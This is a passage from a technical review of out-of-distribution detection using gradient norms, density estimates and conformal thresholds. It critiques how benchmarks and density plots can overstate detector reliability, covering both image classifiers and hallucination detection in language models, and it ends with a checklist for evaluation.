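Montazeran and Köthe applied the same layer-by-layer score to their partly trained Glow networks. When a network trained on SVHN was tested on single images, the AUROCs on four OOD sets fell from 0.96–0.99 after ten epochs (passes through the training data) to 0.91–0.94 after 250. They conclude that the detector relies on simple features such as colour and texture, which a network learns early.

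Stopping early didn't always help. For ImageNet32 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.89 after 40 epochs and 0.999 after full training. The epoch used for the reported results also varied with the training set and batch size, and was chosen from about ten candidates. If it was chosen by AUROC on the OOD sets, as seems likely, a researcher without OOD data couldn't make the same choice.

Their results for fully trained networks also conflict with those of Dauncey and colleagues. For a Glow network trained on ImageNet32 and tested on one image at a time, they measured AUROCs above 0.999 on CelebA and CIFAR-10, where Dauncey and colleagues had measured 0.30 and 0.44. They fitted the normal curves to the ID test images and drew their evaluation images from the same set, which gives the detector an advantage, but two fitted numbers per layer can hardly account for so large a difference. Image processing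 is a more likely cause, since Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the resizing algorithm can greatly affect such detectors.

### KDE detectors that use features

Erdil and colleagues estimate one-dimensional densities with actual KDEs, but of features rather than gradients. Each KDE estimates the density of one channel's average over the image, using 5,000 training images. A logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of the channels' densities. They learn the weights and choose the bandwidths using adversarially altered training images in place of OOD data.

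A single channel can't sharply lower a weighted sum of densities, as it can a sum of log densities. If one of 1,000 channels has a density of zero, the weighted sum loses only that channel's contribution, whereas the sum of logs becomes minus infinity.

They also compared KDEs with normal curves for a network trained on CIFAR-100. These are the FPR95 values:

| OOD data | Whole layer, normal | Whole layer, KDE | Each channel, normal | Each channel, KDE |
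|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.5% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 17.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 24.3% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| LSUN | 28.7% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| iSUN | 29.5% | 33.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from estimating one channel at a time. Replacing the normal curve with a KDE usually made whole-layer detection worse. For single channels, it helped on three datasets but not on SVHN.

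In *A Simple and Effective Method for Uncertainty Quantification and OOD Detection*, Ma, Colburn and Principe (2025) estimate one density from all 640 features of a CIFAR-10 network. They call it an information potential field, but it is a Gaussian KDE without the normalising constant. Its AUROC against SVHN was 93.2%, compared with 92.9% for a detector that fits a normal distribution to each class. They chose the bandwidth that gave the highest AUROC, apparently using SVHN, so the 0.3-point lead is not good evidence that the KDE is the better detector.

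Ma and colleagues were surprised that the kernel density estimate worked so well, because they advise against using one above 20 dimensions. But a poor density estimate can still rank images usefully. If the bandwidth is small compared with the distances between images, the largest bump dominates the sum, and −log f̂ is roughly the squared distance to the nearest training image divided by 2b². The detector then behaves much like a nearest-neighbour detector.

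### What a KDE detector for last-layer norms would need

A detector based on last-layer gradient norms would need only a one-dimensional KDE, but the KDE would have to be fitted to in-distribution images that the network hasn't trained on. The network is usually more confident about its training images, so their norms are larger than those of held-out images under the uniform target and smaller under the predicted-class target.

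The threshold should come from different held-out images than the density curve, because each image used for the curve raises the density at its own norm. Suppose the curve is estimated from 1,000 norms drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, using Silverman's bandwidth of 0.23. Each image then adds 0.0018 to the density at its own norm. This raises the density by only 3% at the edge of the middle 95% of norms, where the density is 0.058, but doubles it at the edge of the middle 99.9%.

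A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would therefore need many more than 1,000 images. With 1,000, only about one norm would lie outside the threshold. The bump it adds to the estimated density could be high enough for the detector to accept other inputs with similar norms, while flagging less extreme norms in the gap between the bump and the main curve. This is much less of a problem at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where about 25 norms lie in each tail.

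Taking logs can also change which norms have a low density. If the log norms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density of the original norms peaks at 0.37 times the median. A detector fitted to the original norms would give this value the highest density and so treat it as the most typical, but on the log axis it lies one standard deviation below the centre.

Once the curve is fixed, the threshold can come with a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a p-value based on ranks:

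p = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as OOD)/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of held-out inputs used to set the threshold. Flagging inputs with p ≤ 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for any score, if new familiar inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out, the guarantee limits only false alarms, so the detector may still miss every OOD input.

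The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets. With one particular set of 1,000 images, the actual rate could easily fall between 3.7% and 6.4%. Bates and colleagues therefore derive stricter p-values that account for the particular set, and bounds on the false-positive rate that hold for all thresholds at once.

The held-out set must contain no OOD images. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that hidden outliers in this set usually make the test flag too few inputs. If 20 of 1,000 held-out images are OOD and have the most extreme scores, a threshold meant to flag 5% of familiar images would flag only about 3%. A threshold meant to flag 1% would flag almost none, and would also miss about half of new OOD images like the hidden ones.

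### A simple quantile rule

A detector that uses a single gradient norm can have the same guarantee without a KDE. Given 1,000 held-out norms, it accepts any input whose norm lies between the 25th smallest and the 25th largest. A new familiar input falls outside this range with probability 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This rule needs no bandwidth, accepts the same inputs if the norms are log-transformed, and can use all the held-out images to set the threshold. If the density of the norms is symmetric with a single peak, the rule accepts almost the same range as a KDE.

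The density detector and the quantile rule differ when the curve is skewed. Under the predicted-class target, the norms of familiar images may cluster near zero. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the density detector accepts norms from 0 to 3.0, ignoring the KDE's error near zero. The quantile rule accepts 0.025 to 3.7, so it flags the smallest norms, which are the most common, and accepts some large ones that the density detector would flag. Flagging the smallest norms can help, though, because an unfamiliar image with a very confident prediction can also have a tiny norm. Someone who expects only large OOD norms can flag just the largest 5%, which here gives the same range as the density detector.

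A KDE is more useful when familiar norms form separate clusters. In the earlier example with half the norms close to 1 and half close to 3, the quantile rule would accept a norm of 2, even though no familiar input has that norm. A KDE would flag it, even with Silverman's overly wide bandwidth. Densities are also useful for combining several numbers, such as the feature term and the output term, because separate quantile ranges would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. The KDE has to be two-dimensional to catch those combinations, since adding two separate log densities treats the terms as independent.

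## Why can a clear separation come from an unreliable detector?

A density plot compares one network's scores on one set of familiar images and one set of unfamiliar ones. If the two curves barely overlap, the score separates those two sets for that network. A deployed detector also has to flag kinds of input the test didn't include, and it may run on a network that was trained differently. In experiments that vary these conditions, the gap between the curves often shrinks or disappears.

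### The same score on other data and other networks

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested GradNorm with four ID datasets, including a 200-class subset of ImageNet. These are the average AUROCs in percent, near-OOD first and far-OOD second:

| ID data | GradNorm | Top softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.90 / 57.55 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 87.58 / 91.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 80.91 / 79.77 |
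| ImageNet-200 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.50 / 90.86 |
| ImageNet | 72.96 / 90.25 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 75.89 / 89.47 |

GradNorm beats both simpler scores on the far-OOD sets for ImageNet but loses to both on the near-OOD sets. Someone who plotted only far-OOD images would think GradNorm was the best of the three.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, GradNorm is barely better than chance, although Huang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 93.12%. The choice of OOD sets can't explain the difference. Both groups used SVHN, Textures and Places365, on which Huang and colleagues averaged 90.9%. The far-OOD average in the table also includes MNIST, but even if GradNorm's AUROC on MNIST were zero, its average on the other three sets would be only 76.7%.

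The difference between the networks is a more likely cause. Huang and colleagues used a ResNet-20 with about 0.27 million weights, while Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 with about 11 million. GradNorm had already done worse on larger networks in the ImageNet experiments. Retraining the same network also changed the result. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the top softmax probability.

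The best detector also depends on the architecture. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The researchers trained each configuration five times. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. For each setting, they then identified the scores that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from the best one.

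On VGG-13, the energy score and the largest logit were usually in this top group for near-OOD images, but scores based on the geometry of the features replaced them for far-OOD images. On the vision transformer, GradNorm reached the top group in only one setting, with TinyImageNet as the ID data and far-OOD images. It reached the top group in four settings when the researchers first projected each feature vector onto the main directions of its predicted class. A small change in preprocessing can therefore make a mediocre score competitive.

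They also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network, using only measurements of how tightly its features cluster by class. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 worked on ResNet-18. But on ImageNet models and fine-tuned vision transformers, a random shortlist of detectors did about as well as the predictor's shortlist of the same length. Researchers still have no dependable way to tell from ID data alone whether GradNorm will work on a new network.

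In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used eight OOD sets to test 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks. The networks were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in their training recipes. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, the particular pairing of network and detector explained 21%, and the choice of detector alone explained only 7%. Without the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

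GradNorm was among the weaker detectors in this test. It did best, or nearly best, on the network trained with the original recipe, which is the kind researchers usually test detectors on.

Newer training recipes can make a network more accurate but its detectors worse. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the original recipe gives a classification accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 89.1% over all detectors and OOD sets. A newer recipe from the torchvision library raises the accuracy to 80.9% but lowers the average AUROC to 74.3%. The newer recipe includes MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities. Networks trained this way have more compressed features, with more values close to zero, and their largest logits vary less, so the recipe changes both of GradNorm's factors.

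Other changes to the training images also improve detection. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of the same image. Training with AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH, a detector that prunes and rescales activations, from 78.2% to 82.2% on ImageNet. Switching from the top softmax probability to ASH on the original network gave a smaller gain.

The implementation may also matter. GRAM, a detector that compares statistics of the activations in many layers, was near the bottom of the ImageNet results in OpenOOD v1.5, with AUROCs of 61.7% for near-OOD images and 79.7% for far-OOD images. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original code, and GRAM had the second-best average rank of their 21 detectors. The networks and some of the OOD sets also differed, so the code may explain only part of the improvement.

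### Familiar objects and telltale artefacts in the test images

An OOD set can contain objects from the classes the network was trained on. *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found objects from ImageNet classes in more than half of the images of some popular OOD sets. It introduced NINCO, a replacement set of 5,879 images checked by hand. NINCO is one of the two near-OOD sets for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5.

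Suppose that a share c of the supposed OOD images are really familiar and score like other familiar images. If the detector has an AUROC of A on the truly unfamiliar images, the test will measure

(1 − c)A + c/2

With c = 0.3, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.85 and an FPR95 of 28.5%. Contamination therefore usually makes a good detector look worse than it is.

A bad detector can also score well on an out-of-distribution test set that contains familiar objects. If it responds to the style of the photographs and ignores what they show, it flags the familiar objects along with everything else, and its measured AUROC can approach 1. A perfect score on a set that nobody has checked is therefore a reason for suspicion, as with the perfect separation of Places from ImageNet that Wu and colleagues reported for one network.

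Checking the images by hand exposes the problem, but the person checking shouldn't see the detector's scores. If a researcher inspects only the OOD images that the detector accepted and removes those with familiar objects, images of familiar objects that the detector flagged stay in the set and count as successes. This would raise the AUROC without any change to the detector.

Image processing can also leave artefacts that let a detector separate images from CIFAR-10 without any information about their classes. Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet because their obvious artefacts make detection trivial. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* still includes a resized LSUN.

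One remedy is to test on an OOD set from the same source as the training data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of the Tiny Images collection, so their images differ mainly in their classes. If a score separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN but not from CIFAR-100, it may be responding to colour or texture.

Another check is to change the appearance of familiar images but keep their classes. Zhang and colleagues added three sets of altered images to the ID side of their ImageNet tests. The first has 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. The second has artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, and the third has newly collected photographs of them. Every detector performed much worse on this test. In a density plot, the altered images would need a third curve. If that curve lies close to the OOD curve, the score measures a change in appearance.

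### Choosing what to plot after seeing the results

A researcher can plot the gradient using different losses, layers, norms, temperatures and projections. If they try them all on the OOD test images and present the plot with the clearest gap, that plot is the best of many attempts.

Chance alone can produce a small gap. Suppose the gradient of each of the digit classifier's 5,120 last-layer weights has the same distribution for digits as for photographs, and the gradients are independent. With 100 images in each group, the AUROC of one weight has a standard error of 0.041. If the researcher picks the best weight and can choose its sign, the AUROC would be about 0.66. With 10,000 images in each group, it would be only 0.52.

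A large test set therefore protects against a gap that arises by chance, but the chosen weight may still fail on other OOD inputs. The weight with the clearest gap might respond to the blue skies in one collection of photographs. The gap would appear again in new photographs from the same collection, because the difference is real, but it might vanish with indoor photographs. Held-out images from the same OOD set can't reveal this, so the researcher has to test on an OOD set that played no part in choosing the weight.

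Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier methods, including ODIN and Mahalanobis, made the same mistake of using test images to choose their settings. They provide separate OOD images for choosing settings, from classes that aren't in the test. They also report an error in the first version of OpenOOD, where the OOD images used to train some methods came from classes that overlapped with the test classes. This turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

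GradNorm has no setting to tune in either benchmark, but its definition already includes the choice of the last layer, the L1 norm and a temperature of 1. Huang and colleagues support these choices with comparisons on the same four OOD sets they use for their main result. OpenOOD v1.5 is a fairer test because the score was fixed by then, and GradNorm did much worse there on CIFAR-10.

### What the two curves mix together

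The ID curve normally includes images that the network misclassifies. For a standard ResNet-50, they make up about 24% of the ImageNet test images. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each detector separates OOD images from correctly classified ID images and from misclassified ones. These are average AUROCs in percent over the 56 networks:

| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Misclassified ID vs OOD | Correct vs misclassified ID |
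|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

The three detectors look equally good when tested only on correctly classified images. But the top softmax probability is often the same for a difficult familiar image as for an unfamiliar one. GradNorm's output term also rises with confidence, so its ID curve probably mixes easy and difficult images in a similar way.

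Studies differ in which ID images they include. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* leaves out the misclassified ones, so that flagging ordinary mistakes doesn't count in a score's favor. This also removes the images that are easiest to confuse with OOD inputs. Leaving out misclassified images would raise the average AUROC of the top softmax probability in the table above from about 85% to 91%.

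The OOD curve has a similar problem, with more serious consequences. Unfamiliar images with confident predictions tend to have large norms under the uniform target, so they lie beneath the ID curve, where readers hardly notice them. Checking the classifier's confidence doesn't catch them either, because it is high.

Suppose a detector accepts 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar images, an FPR95 of 20%. The network is more than 95% confident about 150 of the 1,000, and the detector accepts 140 of these. A system that already ignores predictions below 95% confidence would act on 150 unfamiliar images without the detector and 140 with it. The detector flags 800 images, but the system would have ignored 790 of them anyway.

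The AUROC and FPR95 for all OOD images together don't show whether the detector's performance differs between images the model classifies with high confidence and those it classifies with low confidence. A researcher can check by drawing a separate curve for each group and computing its FPR95.

### Can a detector work on every kind of unfamiliar input?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath, 2021) proved that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. For any detector that judges one input at a time and accepts 95% of familiar inputs, we can construct a distribution on which it does worse than chance by drawing familiar inputs and keeping only those it accepts. The detector accepts every input from this new distribution, so its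 FPR95 is 100%, compared with 95% for a detector that accepts inputs at random.

One could reply that these inputs are ordinary familiar images that nobody wants to flag. The formal definition in OpenOOD v1.5 excludes them from OOD inputs, because it requires OOD inputs to lie where familiar inputs almost never occur. Under that definition, a perfect detector is at least conceivable, and it would accept exactly the region where familiar inputs occur.

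In practice nobody knows that region, and a gradient norm isn't enough to identify it. Whatever range of norms the detector accepts, some images that the familiar distribution would never produce have norms in that range. A distribution of such images is OOD by definition, yet the detector accepts all of them. Detection is still possible under the theorem, but a researcher has to state which unfamiliar inputs matter for an application and test the detector on those.

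*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a different objection to detectors that use a classifier's outputs or features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs to learn only the features that separate them. If a picture of an aeroplane has features typical of one of the two, the network may classify it with high confidence, while a familiar picture that could be either a cat or a dog gets a low-confidence prediction. Uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to therefore doesn't measure how unfamiliar the input is. The paper argues that larger models, more data and combinations of feature and output scores don't remove this mismatch.

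Grünefeld and colleagues make a related point when they explain why they don't test their gradient norm on OOD detection. A linear classifier can't be very uncertain about an input far from its decision boundary, even if the input is also far from all the training data.

This follows from the algebra for a two-class classifier, where the logit w · x determines the probability p = σ(w · x). The gradient of p with respect to w is p(1 − p)x. If one input has a logit of 2, an input ten times as far from the origin in the same direction has a logit of 20. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.105 for the first input to 0.000000002 for the second, so the second input's gradient is about five million times smaller, even though x is ten times as large.

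If a large gradient of p indicates an unfamiliar input, the distant input looks extremely familiar. It also looks more familiar than the other input under both losses. With the uniform target, large norms indicate familiar inputs, and the distant input's norm is about 13 times as large as the other's. With the predicted-class target, small norms indicate familiar inputs, and the distant input's norm is almost zero.

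The best evidence against this objection is that all 21 detectors in *One Model, Many Behaviors* separated OOD images from misclassified ID images better than chance on the ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, so they do more than find inputs that are hard to classify. But the results for the other 55 networks show that the link between such scores and unfamiliarity depends on the training recipe. A classifier's gradient norm can be a useful proxy for unfamiliarity on networks and inputs like those tested, but there is little reason to trust it elsewhere.

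### Language models and wrong answers

Most gradient studies of language models test whether a score predicts a wrong answer, often called a hallucination. This differs from OOD detection because a model can give a wrong answer to a question similar to its training data, or a right answer to an unusual one. The results still show how well gradient scores generalize to other models and datasets.

Grünefeld and colleagues used the squared norm of the gradient of the average probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Averaged over the four language models they tested, the norm alone had an AUROC of 0.52 on TriviaQA's factual questions and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. Their reported 0.63 on TruthfulQA comes from combining the norm with p(1 − p), which needs no gradient and reached 0.60 on its own. On TriviaQA, the combination reached 0.61 and p(1 − p) alone reached 0.60.

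The gain of 0.03 on TruthfulQA is statistically significant, and the combination did better than the other methods tested, but those methods were weak on TruthfulQA. One of them, asking the model whether its own answer is correct, had an AUROC of 0.55 there and 0.69 on TriviaQA.

The models also differed. For Phi-4, the gradient norm alone reached 0.63 on TruthfulQA, while p(1 − p) was more useful for both Llama models. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the estimates from three models and tested it on the fourth, it did no better than chance. In some cases the relation between norm and correctness had reversed. A threshold chosen on one language model may therefore classify correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round on another.

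Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, got much better results with a trained detector that uses the gradient's direction and ignores its size. For each question, they compute the gradient of the loss on a fixed reply such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", regardless of what the model would have answered. In every layer, they measure this gradient's cosine similarity to the average gradients of three groups of questions: those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those it declined to answer. A small neural network then uses these similarities to predict which group the question belongs to.

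*Grad Detect* separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86 across eleven models and four sets of questions. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's confidence and 0.69 to 0.77 for a classifier trained on hidden activations. But that classifier used only the last layer, whereas *Grad Detect* used all of them. Training the classifier on activations from every layer would be a fairer test of whether the gradient is needed.

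Kamat and colleagues illustrate the method with projections that show clearly separated groups. They made the projections with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the group labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The detector classifies only 71% to 78% of answers correctly when half of them are right and half are wrong. A reader who saw only the projections would expect far fewer errors.

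Their claim that the last five layers contain over 97% of the useful signal is also weaker than it sounds. The last five layers alone keep 98% to 99% of the full detector's accuracy, but the first five alone keep 96% to 97%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the signal here, because random guessing would keep much of it. If the full detector is right 76% of the time, a coin toss, which is right half the time, would keep 66% of that accuracy.

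In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) plot kernel density estimates of what they call a gradient, which is the average size of the change in the most likely word's probability from one step of the answer to the next. If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the changes are 0.4 and 0.3, and the "gradient" is 0.35. It is not taken with respect to the model's weights, so a program can compute it without backpropagation. Readers looking for density plots of gradients in language models therefore need to check which meaning applies.

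The plots still show how much density curves vary. Alansari and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA, on an Arabic translation of it, and on HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions. On the original English questions, the curves for true and hallucinated answers differed noticeably for three models, and for a fourth, Qwen2.5, they had two humps. On the translated questions, the curves mostly overlapped. On HalluScore, they separated again for nearly all the models.

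For a model called Allam, the curves for this and similar features looked better separated on HalluScore than on the English questions. Yet the detector trained on all the features did worse on HalluScore, with an AUROC of 63.6% compared with 69.9% on the English questions. Alansari and colleagues conclude that clearer visual separation doesn't necessarily mean better detection. Their example isn't conclusive, because each curve shows a single feature while the detector combines many. The six-point difference could also be due to chance, since each test set has only about 200 answers.

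Their transfer tests are stronger evidence. For the model Aya, a detector trained and tested on English questions had an AUROC of 82.9%. When they trained it on HalluScore instead, its AUROC on the same questions fell to 50.8%. For Silma, the AUROC on the translated questions fell from 78.9% to 43.3% when they trained the detector on questions in English. For Phi-4-mini, the AUROC in the same test barely changed, from 77.6% to 78.0%. For transfer between languages, they also rescaled the features of the training and test sets separately. That requires a whole batch of test answers, which wouldn't be available to a detector that scores answers one by one.

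*CrossHallu* also shows how a metric can mislead. On HalluScore, the detector for Phi-4-mini had an F1 score of 97.8% but an AUROC of 57.0%. F1 combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught, so a detector that flagged every answer would get the same score if 197 of the 206 test answers were hallucinations.

### Checks for a gradient density plot

Anyone who publishes a gradient density plot as evidence for a detector can rule out most of these problems with the following checks:

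1. Choose the loss, target, layer, norm and sign before looking at the OOD test scores. If the choice needs OOD data, use sets that the final test leaves out.
2. Set the threshold on held-out ID inputs and keep it for every OOD set.
3. Test several OOD sets, including a near-OOD set from the same source as the training data. Give the result for each set, since an average can hide a failure.
4. Have someone who can't see the scores check a random sample of each OOD set for familiar objects.
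5. Add familiar inputs with blur, noise or a different style, and report how many the detector flags.
6. Train the network several times with different random seeds, and repeat the test with other training recipes and architectures. Three runs were enough to reveal GradNorm's instability on CIFAR-10.
7. Draw separate curves for correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs, and for OOD inputs with confident and unsure predictions.
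8. Compare the gradient score with the top softmax probability, the energy score, the size of h, and the product of that size and the energy score. For a gradient from an earlier layer, give the same detector the activations of that layer.
9. For a language model, state whether the test concerns unfamiliar questions or wrong answers, and test the detector on a dataset and a model that it wasn't trained on.
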